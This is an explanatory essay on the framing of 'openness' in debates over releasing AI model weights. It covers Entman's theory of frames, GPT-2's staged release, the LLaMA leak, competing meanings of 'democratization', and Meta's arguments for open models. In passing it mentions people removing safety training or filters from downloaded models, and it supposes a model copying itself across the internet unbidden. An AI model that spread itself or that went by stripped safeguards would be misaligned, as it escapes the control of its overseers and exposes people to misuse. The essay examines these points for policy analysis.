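# The framing and rhetoric of openness in public debates about AI

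## What "open" means for an AI model, and what a frame is

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who may have a copy of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes models that anyone can download, and the American company Meta did the same with its Llama series. Anthropic keeps its models on private servers and sells access to them. OpenAI and Google give away some models but hold back their most capable ones. People have argued in public since at least 2019 about which practice is better and whether governments should restrict downloads.

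The debate over releasing AI models relies on a small set of terms. Supporters of release talk about democratization, innovation and transparency, and some of them call their opponents doomers (people who think AI could cause a catastrophe) or incumbents (established firms guarding their position). Opponents talk about misuse, bad actors and models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. The word "open" covers releases that provide very different things, so a good deal depends on what a speaker means by it.

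### What a developer can release

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict text, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights hold much of what the model has learned.

A model's weights need code to run, and producing them requires other ingredients. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parts of a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) into datasets, code and weights. The datasets include the large body of text used in the first round of training and smaller sets of examples and human preferences used in later rounds. The code includes separate programs for cleaning the data and for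 training, testing and running the model. A company then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, standing instructions to the model, filters that block some content, and logs of what users do. A developer can publish or withhold each of these parts separately. The paper came out of a February 2024 meeting held by Mozilla and Columbia University, and its authors include people from Meta and from open-source organizations, but a critic of openness could use the inventory just as well.

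An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a paid interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains how this difference affects researchers. Text entered into a closed model passes through a hidden procedure that may involve several models and extra steps before and after them, so a researcher cannot tell what each part contributed to the answer. With open weights, the researcher can enter any text and see the probability that the model gives to every possible continuation.

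*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them. Users can customize them much further, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training them further on the user's own examples. Users can also run them on their own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send confidential data to anyone else. The developer cannot withdraw them, and by default cannot see what people do with them.

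Both camps argue from this same list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, treats fine-tuning as a benefit when it adapts a model to a neglected language or to medical note-taking, and as a danger when it undoes the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Sites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models, because the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, while the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everybody at once.

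People disagree about which items on the list are benefits and which are dangers. *Open AI in the Wild*, a 2026 study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, whose members run models on their own computers, found users who wanted to remove safeguards and saw this as a benefit. They objected to a company deciding what they may ask. They also valued control over their data and a model that would not change unless they changed it. The study concludes that open models serve these users more as tools for autonomy than as a means of democratization.

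Having a model's weights also doesn't guarantee that someone can use them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026 with a plan to publish the weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights would need 2,800 gigabytes, about 400 times as much memory as Stable Diffusion needed and far more than a home computer has.

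### Why "open source" fits software better

Programmers write ordinary software as source code, text that other programmers can read, and another program turns it into something a machine can run. Anyone who has the source code can find out why the software behaves as it does, change a line and rebuild it. An open-source license grants the right to do this and to share the result.

Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, so it is unclear what counts as its source. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks it is the training data, because the data programs the network. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, Schneier (2024) concluded that a definition that lets developers withhold data makes no sense. The main reply is that people who want to change a model seldom start again from the data. They fine-tune the weights, so the weights are what they need.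 Basdevant and colleagues left the question open, and each answer has drawbacks. A person with only the weights has no simple way to remove one fraudulent or private record from the model without retraining it. A rule that demands all the data would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing it.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the established definition of open-source software, has taken a middle position. It holds that releasing the weights alone is not enough, because without the training code outsiders cannot repeat the process or find where a bias entered. However, its 2024 Open Source AI Definition requires detailed information about the training data but not always the data itself. This is the compromise that Schneier attacked.

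By either standard, most models called open source are only open-weight. Meta released its Llama models without training code and under a license that restricts their use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that "open" often overstates how transparent a release is, and asks developers to name the parts they are sharing. Developers have reasons to stay vague. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls equating open weights with open source "a useful rhetorical device", and points out that the open-source label can exempt developers from some duties under the European Union's AI Act.

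There are many steps between a private model and one published with all its parts, and Kapoor and colleagues admitted that their division of models into open and closed was "reductive, but useful". They reasonably argue that most of the disputed risks begin when the developer releases the weights, after which it can set license terms but cannot force users to follow them. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release, an asymmetry that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats as a defining feature of open-weight releases. The two-way division therefore marks a real threshold for control, but it is a poor guide to transparency, because a model can count as open while its training data stays secret.

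### What a frame is

In communication research, a "frame" is a choice of words that makes some aspects of an issue prominent. Scholars in the field most often borrow Robert Entman's definition. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. In that frame, certain foreign civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the moral judgment was that the rebels were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was to support the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and one sentence can include several.

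On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about a Meta model that had leaked. Their letter included arguments from both sides of the debate over openness. They wrote that open-source AI can help make sure that AI systems are safe and the field is "not dominated by a few select corporations", but they also warned that open-source models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors", while centralized models can adapt to abuse.

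| Entman's element | The sentence for release | The sentence against |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Domination of the field | Fraud, privacy intrusions and other crime |
| Cause | A few large corporations | Models that nobody can withdraw |
| Judgment | Domination is unfair and unsafe | The users who matter are "bad actors" |
| Remedy | Open-source AI | Central control (implied) |

Neither sentence is false, and they don't contradict each other, but the one about corporations leaves out fraudsters and the one about fraudsters leaves out the market. Entman considered what a frame omits as important as what it includes. The senators also give centralization a different value in each frame. Elsewhere in the letter they describe "centralization" as a threat to innovation, then count being easier to control as an advantage of "centralized" models. They do present both views, while most speakers present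 only one.

Entman also took up the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame is most powerful once it is built into the ordinary name of a thing. After that, anyone who uses a different name risks sounding odd or going unheard. "Open source" is such a name. Someone who instead says "downloadable weights under a restrictive license" is more accurate but will probably lose the audience's attention.

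### From OpenAI's founding to the LLaMA leak

The language of openness was in use before there were many AI models to download. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Their founding statement said that AI should be spread widely "in the spirit of liberty". The version on the company's website today says "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015), but *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the statement from that day with the ending "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted that wording. The founders had therefore attached a safety condition to openness from the start. Their concrete promises were also narrower than the company's name suggests. They said they would encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code,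 and would share any patents, but the statement contains no promise to publish trained models.

OpenAI applied the condition in February 2019 to GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the dataset, the training code and the full weights, citing the danger of fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released a model about 8% of the size instead. In May it called its approach "staged release". It would release larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each, while selected partners examined the biggest. OpenAI released the full model in November and had by then found no evidence of misuse, according to Kapoor and colleagues. That finding does not show whether the caution was unnecessary, because the people most likely to misuse the full model did not have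 it during those months.

OpenAI had called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, an idea borrowed from computer security. Public debate reduced this to a question of whether to publish. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an appeal in the online magazine The Gradient, recorded a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release".

The start-up Stability AI tried the other policy in August 2022, when it put the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online, allowing commercial use and asking for ethical conduct in the license. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the model as "a single file" that compressed humanity's visual information into a few gigabytes. The company included a filter against unwanted images, but it was part of the software around the model. Users could adjust it, and many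 got around it. Pornography made with offshoots of the model soon spread, including images of real people who had not consented, and opponents of release have cited the case ever since.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), cited the company's "commitment to open science" and spoke of "further democratizing access". It also limited the license to noncommercial research and said Meta would approve access case by case. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that about a week later, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. Meta told reporters that its strategy balanced "responsibility and openness", and asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a copy, claiming that it infringed Meta's rights.

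Meta described LLaMA as open science, while Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*, presented the leak as part of a contest between open and closed research, although Meta had not chosen to give everyone the weights. By June, both the senators and the people who objected to their letter were calling LLaMA "open source". Its license still barred commercial use, so it was not open source in the strict sense.

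VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* collected those objections, which include many of the arguments in the later debate. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models, and that governments often do better to regulate uses of a technology than its availability. Others questioned motives. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, said that makers of proprietary software see open source as competition they would rather not have. The head of one start-up said, without offering evidence, that it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together.

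### Who is speaking

Model developers are on both sides of the debate, usually the one that suits their product. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a firm such as Moonshot, which lacks the computers to serve every customer, gains reach when others host its model. Chip makers and cloud companies can also gain from release because they sell or rent the machines that downloaded models run on, though closed developers are their customers too. Investors may hold shares in start-ups that build on free models, in closed laboratories, or in both.

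Other speakers have less money at stake. Open-source organizations such as Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Initiative apply habits and definitions from software. Safety researchers worry most about misuse and about the fact that a released model can't be recalled, but not all of them want models closed. Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model as far as they can show it to be safe. Critics of corporate power doubt that the companies on either side are giving much away. David Gray Widder and colleagues, for example, argue that even the most open models remain out of reach for people without a data center's worth of computing power.

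Governments have started using these words too. At a conference in Shanghai in 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". That July, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

Several kinds of evidence bear on this vocabulary, and none answers every question about it. Conceptual analysis can show that a word has two meanings and that an argument shifts from one to the other, but not that the argument misled anyone. Blog posts, open letters and testimony record what speakers chose to say, but readers have to infer their motives. Researchers who code and count the contents of newspaper articles can establish which frames journalists repeated, though Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. A close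 study of how the press covered one event gives more detail but generalizes less. Statutes show which definitions lawmakers adopted, though rarely whose wording persuaded them. Audits of released models and measurements of computing power can check the factual claims inside a frame, such as whether an "open" model came with its data. Only polls and experiments observe the public's reactions directly, and their results can depend on how a question is framed. In surveys about AIDS that Entman used as an example, a majority supported the rights of patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

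## Democratization, innovation and transparency: what the words claim

The words "democratization", "innovation" and "transparency" each cover several claims, and releasing a model can make one of these claims true while another remains false.

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compared Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, with the established definition of open-source software. It found that most users could download, change and redistribute the model. But Meta withheld the training data, prohibited a list of uses, and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license.

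### Four kinds of democratization

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies use "democratization" to mean four different things: the democratization of AI use, development, profits and governance.

Democratizing use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Microsoft spoke of taking AI "from the ivory towers", and Stability AI spoke of empowering billions of people to make art. This claim holds only if cost, hardware and skill no longer keep people out. Publishing weights helps with some of these barriers, but so do cheaper subscriptions, simpler interfaces and better internet access. A closed model with a free chat window may widen use more than a downloadable model that needs an expensive machine.

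Democratizing development means that more people take part in designing and building AI. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Outsiders can take part to very different degrees. Over a thousand volunteers around the world spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it. Someone who downloads a finished model joins after its makers have chosen the data and the languages. The philosopher Ting-an Lin doubts that adapting such a model changes much. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin (2024) warned that if many developers start from the same few models, their products may repeat the same faults, so that a person whom one system wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere.

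Democratizing profits means sharing out the money that AI companies make. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Governments could tax the profits and pay everyone a basic income. Another proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have companies commit to donating part of their profits if these exceeded a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Both proposals require transferring money, which publishing a model does not do.

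Democratizing governance means giving the people whom AI affects a say in whether and how companies build, release and use it. They can have that say through legislatures or through citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out a framework for judging such arrangements. Its criteria include whether the company or agency in charge can bind itself, technically and legally, to the public's decision, whether the public knows that the process exists, and whether outside organizations are strong enough to hold that company or agency to its promise. A survey of users would meet few of these conditions.

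| Meaning | What would have to be true | What the release of Llama 3.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Cost, hardware and skill no longer keep many people out | Helped people and firms with suitable machines |
| Development | Outsiders can shape how the model works | Helped in part: users can fine-tune the model but cannot retrain it on the original data |
| Profits | Money from AI reaches people outside the companies that earn it | Very little: users save on fees, but Meta does not share its earnings |
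| Governance | Affected people take part in binding decisions | Nothing: Meta alone chose the license and controls the next version |

Even for development, the release gave outsiders less than open-source software usually does. The chipmakers Intel and AMD regularly improve the parts of the open-source operating system Linux that support their hardware, and their changes go into the version everybody uses. Nobel and colleagues see no equivalent for open weights. Without the training data, an outsider cannot confidently predict how changing one part of a model would affect the rest.

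The four aims can also conflict. A program that discovers drugs can also be used to discover poisons, and the public might reasonably want only licensed laboratories to have it. Seger and colleagues point out that the benefits could still spread widely, because everyone could get the resulting medicines. In that case, democratic governance would reduce access to the program. If a company has already published the weights, the public no longer has this option, because nobody can recall them.

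### Access and control

Some philosophers think "democratizing" is the wrong word for wider access. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues recall the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s children's toy that contained real uranium. It gave the public wider access to uranium, but hardly anyone today regrets the rules against it. They argue that democracy is valuable because it gives people a fair, free and equal way to decide public matters together. Wider access does not provide that. A promise to spread the benefits of AI does not provide it either, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a benefit and who receives it.

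The uranium example shows only that access can be bad, not that language models are much like uranium, and the essay does not say that they are. The point about control is stronger. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) frames it as a point of grammar, that one can democratize a company's board but not a tool. A public with democratic power over a tool may well vote to restrict it. Seger and colleagues explain that the choice of word matters because "democratization" carries a hidden assumption that the public would have chosen the release if asked. They suggest that people who only mean access should say "broad accessibility" instead.

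A company could answer that everybody understands the looser meaning. People said 3D printers had been "democratized" without thinking of elections, and *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that NLP and ML researchers also mostly use the word to mean access. But the looser meaning may involve more than access. One reader of *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, an online post about Seger's work, remarked that nobody speaks of the democratization of smartphones. This is probably because a 3D printer lets its owner make things that only factories made before, while a phone mostly lets its owner use what others have made. On that reading, the word fits open weights better than a chat window, because people can make new models from the weights.

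None of this determines how an audience understands the word. Newspaper readers may take it to mean "free of charge", or may vaguely approve of it because they think democracy is good.

Mia Lykou Lund, an intern at the Open Source Initiative, defended open source in *Preserving Open Values in artificial intelligence*, a reply to the critics David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker. Lund wrote that open source "doesn't promise democratization" but can help to bring it about when governments also take political measures. If large companies grow rich on volunteers' work, Lund blames the way wealth is distributed, not openness. Lund also quotes the critics' own concession that the most open kind of AI is necessary, though not sufficient, for a democratized field.

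This is a fair defense of the open-source movement but a poor one of the companies, several of which explicitly promised democratization. The concession also needs qualifying. Openness is not strictly necessary for democratic governance, since a legislature can regulate a closed model and a government could own one. It is much closer to necessary for outsiders who want to build their own systems or check a company's claims without its permission. Chatham House, a British policy institute, adds that openness can reduce the risk of a few organizations controlling powerful technology and keeping its benefits. That claim is about preventing concentration, and it can be true even without any public vote. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) accepts that open source alone will struggle to democratize access, since few organizations have the computers and staff to use a model. It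 proposes public infrastructure and institutions to run open models.

Critics who say that real democratization means collective governance also need to show that more collective governance would be good. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer eight common skeptical arguments of this sort but concede that democratizing AI may have drawbacks and that people still disagree about what it means.

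### Innovation: products, prices and the frontier

Someone who says that open models drive innovation may mean that people build new products with them, that AI gets cheaper, or that the best models in the world improve faster.

The claim about products is the strongest. A model is not very useful until someone builds a product around it. Downloadable weights let engineers do that without a closed developer's restrictions or the risk that it will raise its prices. Nobel and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash were among the companies using Llama, for work such as customer service, reviewing documents and writing code. But a list of users doesn't show how much the open weights contributed. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune its models, on its own servers and under its own rules, so some of the same products would have existed anyway. The claim depends on there being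 products that a paid interface would have ruled out or made too expensive, such as a tool that handles data too confidential to send to another company.

Lower prices are a separate matter. Free weights save users the developer's fee, but someone still has to pay for the machines that run the model. Prices will fall if several companies compete to run the same model, or if closed developers have to charge less to keep their customers. A release makes both more likely but doesn't guarantee either. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, a draft law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma describe a start-up that fine-tunes an open model but cannot afford to run it at scale, and so loses to a large technology company that offers the same model more cheaply on its own cloud. Lower prices also let more people use AI and experiment with it, but they don't directly add to what it can do.

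The claim that release improves the best models is the hardest to establish. Nobel and colleagues argued in a 2024 article that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build something like Llama 3. In software, a programmer who dislikes where a project is going can copy the source code and take it in another direction, which is called a fork. Apple built Darwin, the core of its Mac operating system, on other people's open-source code. They argue that a fine-tuned Llama is not a true fork, because the people who fine-tune it cannot rebuild the model from its original data or work out that data from the model, and they must redo their changes whenever Meta releases a better version.

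That argument is right about copying a model but proves less about progress. Researchers can study an open model, read about how its developer trained it, and use what they learn in a new model with different data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma seem to accept this in their later article, *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), which warns that openness can save adversaries years of work and billions of dollars in building systems that rival American ones, and gives DeepSeek as an example. The two positions are compatible, because catching up with the best models is easier than surpassing them, and because published methods may help a rival more than weights do. Whether a claim about openness holds can therefore depend on which part of a release the speaker means.

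"Innovation" also suggests that faster is better. Seger and colleagues question this, because more capable AI could do more damage and governments may not write rules quickly enough. So someone can agree that a release would speed up progress and count that as a reason against the release.

### Transparency: from weights to accountability

Anyone can see the weights of Llama 3.2, so researchers can test the model without asking Meta. But the weights are much harder to understand than a program's source code.

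Outsiders can know what data a model was trained on only if the developer discloses it, and Meta did not. Nobel and colleagues mention language models' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text. People who have only the weights can observe this pattern, or a more serious bias, and guess at its source, but they cannot check the training data.

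A person with access to a model's training data and weights might still not understand why it gave a particular answer. The data would show what the model could have learned from, and the weights would let someone repeat the calculation, but an explanation would have to connect the two in terms a person can follow. Developers of closed models have both the data and the weights and still face this problem, so publishing everything would not solve it, though it would let more people work on it.

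Accountability also requires that somebody outside the company be able to find a fault, establish who is responsible, and make them correct it or pay for it. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, investigators will want the car's logs, which can show whether a sensor failed or the software mistook the pedestrian for something else. The weights do not contain that record, so Nobel and colleagues treat logs, audit trails and incident reports as a separate part of an AI system that can be open or closed.

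COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The company behind it kept its workings secret. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed its predictions and reported racial bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly marked Black people as high risk more often than white people. Outsiders were able to expose a serious problem in a closed system because they had its predictions. Later research found that the program was equally accurate across racial groups, and that when groups reoffend at different rates, no program can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. More openness from the start would have let courts and the public argue about fairness earlier, but it would not have decided which definition to use or forced anyone to change the program.

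Openness can even make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a user strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and someone else uses the result to cause harm, the original developer can say that it released a responsible product. A company can also publish its flattering test results and withhold the rest, a practice Nobel and colleagues call "selective transparency". The claim that open models are transparent therefore holds for the weights but is weak when applied to the company.

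### What other fields mean by "open"

Arguments that invoke democratization, innovation or transparency tend to start with something people may do with a model, such as download or inspect it, and end with a benefit to society. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) studied how other disciplines handle that step. They collected records of 224,123 academic articles from 1980 to 2024 with "open" or "openness" in the title, and used a statistical program to sort the abstracts into 80 topics. From these they picked 98 concepts, ranging from open markets to open-heart surgery, and looked up at least five formal definitions of each.

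One classification groups concepts of openness under three themes. Interactivity covers exchange between a thing's inside and outside, such as access, inspection, reuse and collaboration. Freedom covers the removal of obstacles and interference, as in an open market. Inclusiveness covers fairness, diversity and democratization. Freedom also includes some unwelcome kinds of openness. An open fracture exposes the body to infection, and an open circuit carries no current. Openness can expose AI systems too. Some attacks work only if the attacker knows a model's inner structure, and people can sometimes recover private training data from published weights. Public debate about open AI mostly keeps the word's pleasant associations from software.

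Paris and colleagues also distinguish between definitions of openness that describe a property of the thing, what people can do with it, or a desired effect. This is more useful for testing a claim than their other distinction. For an AI model, the property might be that it comes with written documentation, the action might be inspecting it, and the effect might be that someone audits it. The Open Source Initiative defines open-source AI by the actions of using, studying, modifying and sharing. Most people could not study a large model even if they had every file, and permission to inspect it does not mean that anyone will. Paris and colleagues recommend stating the property, the action and the effect, so that a developer who promises democratization has to say which feature of the release is supposed to produce it.

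Free textbooks are open educational resources, but they do not make education open to someone who has no time to study. Similarly, a thousand downloadable models might leave the field of AI about as closed as before.

The method has limits, some of them noted in the paper. The search covered only English-language academic work, and the program could miss rare concepts. Different fields may also use the same word for different ideas, and research on open circuits is probably of little relevance to AI policy. The study is more useful for suggesting questions about openness than for establishing what the word ought to mean.

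### Openness as a governance choice

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop held to see how people who work on the subject would choose among the many meanings of "open". Seventy-five people registered, including 41 academics, 15 people from civil society and 11 from industry. In groups of seven to nine, participants described the world they wanted in ten years, planned actions to reach it and listed research questions.

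The groups mostly agreed on the world they wanted, which included shared prosperity and democratic control of AI. They also wanted transparency to mean that developers, institutions and the public answer to each other, not just that companies disclose information. Their plans for action were harder to reconcile. One called for a "safe harbor for open developers", which would protect them from legal penalties, while another called for liability for foreseeable harms. One group wrote that openness should be compulsory and also that systems should stay closed when necessary to protect marginalized communities.

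The paper identifies four tensions behind such proposals. Participants differed over whether openness is good in itself or only as a means to something else, whether to release more models or help people use existing ones, and whether openness should be mandatory or conditional. Some seemed to think that openness was enough to spread power, while others thought that this depended on who builds and governs the systems. One group's notes included the equation "open = unbiased", which others at the workshop would have rejected.

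Smith and colleagues conclude that openness in AI is "a negotiated governance choice" and not a neutral technical property. They add that companies gain from the disagreement. Respectable reasons exist for almost any degree of openness, so a company can choose the degree that suits its business and then pick the principle that supports it.

The workshop cannot show how common these views are, and most participants worked in the United States. The organizers deliberately did not seek consensus, so its absence is weak evidence that agreement is impossible. The researchers also identified the tensions mainly from conflicting proposals in the notes, and seldom from arguments between participants. Still, many participants knew the technical definitions well, and at least one worked for the organization that maintains the best-known one. They disagreed about what openness is for and who should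 decide its limits, and a better definition of "open" would not resolve those disagreements.

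## Meta's case for open models, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, five months after it announced LLaMA, Meta released Llama 2 and this time let most businesses use it. Mark Zuckerberg argued that more developers can build things with an open model and more people can find and fix its faults. On July 23, 2024, he expanded these remarks into a long public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside Llama 3.1. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models of the time. Zuckerberg called Llama open source throughout the letter, although its license still kept it from being open source in the strict sense.

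The letter makes separate cases for developers, for Meta and for the world. Some of its premises were empirical claims that people could check in 2024, others were predictions, and a few were judgments about what matters.

### Linux, developers and Apple

Zuckerberg began his case for open models with the history of operating systems. Large technology companies once built their own closed versions of Unix, and Linux, which anyone could modify, eventually overtook them. Few people dispute that history, but Zuckerberg's claim that AI would develop the same way was a prediction. As part of it, he said Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

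The comparison with Linux is weakest on how the software improves, since outsiders could not contribute to the next Llama as chipmakers do to Linux. A defender can answer that outsiders still do useful work around a model, such as writing programs that run it efficiently on different chips. This part of the comparison has held up. When Meta released a large open-weight model in October 2026, its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), listed seven programs that could already run it, on chips from four manufacturers.

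The prediction did not come true by its stated date. Ars Technica, in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), described the reaction to the Llama family as middling. Open models gained on closed ones, but mainly because of Chinese developers. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that without two American releases in one week of October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

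Zuckerberg listed five benefits for developers. They could adapt a model to their own data, avoid dependence on one supplier, keep their data private, pay less, and invest in a standard that would last. He claimed that running the largest Llama 3.1 on one's own machines cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The next price cut could make that figure out of date, and only people with large enough machines could benefit from the saving.

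The promised independence is incomplete, because a developer can keep a downloaded model forever but still depends on Meta for the next one. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and did not publish the weights of another model in its main series for sixteen months. In the meantime, developers could keep running Llama or switch to another company's open model, whereas customers of a closed model have to switch when its supplier retires it.

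Zuckerberg's case that open models benefit Meta began with a complaint about Apple, which he said taxes developers, applies arbitrary rules and blocks products that Meta wants to put on Apple's devices. A competitor that controlled the leading AI model, he argued, could constrain Meta in the same way. This is a reason for Meta to have its own model, but not to give it away. His reason for giving it away was that if only Meta used Llama, nobody else would build tools for it, and it would do no better than the closed versions of Unix.

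Zuckerberg also explained why Meta lost little by giving Llama away. He said that competition was so close that publishing one model would not give rivals a massive advantage, and that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. Several closed developers did, which he said was one reason they lobbied governments against open source. Meta's commercial interest might lead readers to discount the letter, but it was also a reason to believe that Meta would keep releasing models for as long as that interest lasted.

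### Accidents, misuse and China

To argue that open models are safer, Zuckerberg divided the harms from AI into unintentional and intentional ones. A model does unintentional harm if it gives bad medical advice, or if it copies itself across the internet without anybody wanting it to. Zuckerberg thought that most worries about AI concerned unintentional harm, and that open models would do less of it because many people can inspect them. His argument assumes that inspection has made open-source software more secure. That is an empirical claim, and it applies to models only in part, because weights are harder to read than source code and old copies of a faulty model stay in use.

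Researchers can test an open model freely, so releasing one probably makes its faults easier to find but harder to correct. That may be a good tradeoff when the fault is bad medical advice, since the damage comes gradually and people can switch to a better version, but it would be a bad one for a model that could spread by itself.

Zuckerberg also recommended that developers use Llama with Meta's safety filters, but anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. In a 2026 description published with Muse Spark Open and quoted by Lambert, Meta said it had given the model extra safety training to resist misuse without such filters.

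To judge the risk of intentional harm, Zuckerberg proposed comparing what a model provides with what people could already find through a search engine. This is an empirical test of marginal risk, so a later model could fail it even if an earlier one passed. Zuckerberg granted that individuals might someday use AI to create entirely new harms, but he predicted that governments and big institutions would be able to check smaller actors because they have more computing power, as long as everyone had "access to similar generations of models". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* later contrasted this passage with his 2025 position.

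Meta's evidence for this prediction was its own social networks, where its larger AI systems stop threats from people with smaller ones. But Meta owns those networks, so it can delete an account in seconds, and it can tolerate missing some. A government cannot stop an engineered virus that quickly or tolerate missing some cases, and more computing power will not instantly vaccinate people. A supporter of release can respond that keeping one company's model closed protects nobody if attackers can get an equal one elsewhere, and that defenders need good tools too. This response is fairly strong for software, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, but much weaker for biology.

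Zuckerberg's last argument was that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China. He said that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model can fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies guard their models poorly. He thought that if models were closed, a few big companies and hostile states would have the best ones, while start-ups and universities would not.

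The premise about poor security is empirical and was plausible. However, theft takes time and can fail, and companies could improve their security, while publication gives the model to every government, including those with weak intelligence services. Zuckerberg's case therefore rests more on a prediction that the United States would gain more from wide use of its models than it would lose by sharing them. It also rests on a value judgment that the United States and its allies ought to lead, a goal that is hard to reconcile with giving everyone similar models. Zuckerberg's solution was for leading American companies to work closely with the government so that it could use each advance first.

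On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, but Meta could not stop it. Three days later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security*. Clegg announced that Meta was making Llama available to American defense and security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. He argued that China and other countries were racing to build open models, and that democracies had an interest in American models winning.

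In July, Zuckerberg had presented openness mainly as good for everyone, with America also benefiting. Clegg put American leadership first. His argument depends on two predictions, that the world will settle on a few open models and that the country that makes them will gain security or influence as a result. The Reuters report raised a problem for the second prediction, because adversaries can also use a model that everyone adopts. Meta replied that a single outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI. That may well be right about an old Llama model, but Meta didn't address whether a newer one would matter. Meta also promoted open-source AI in a paid newspaper post.

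### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

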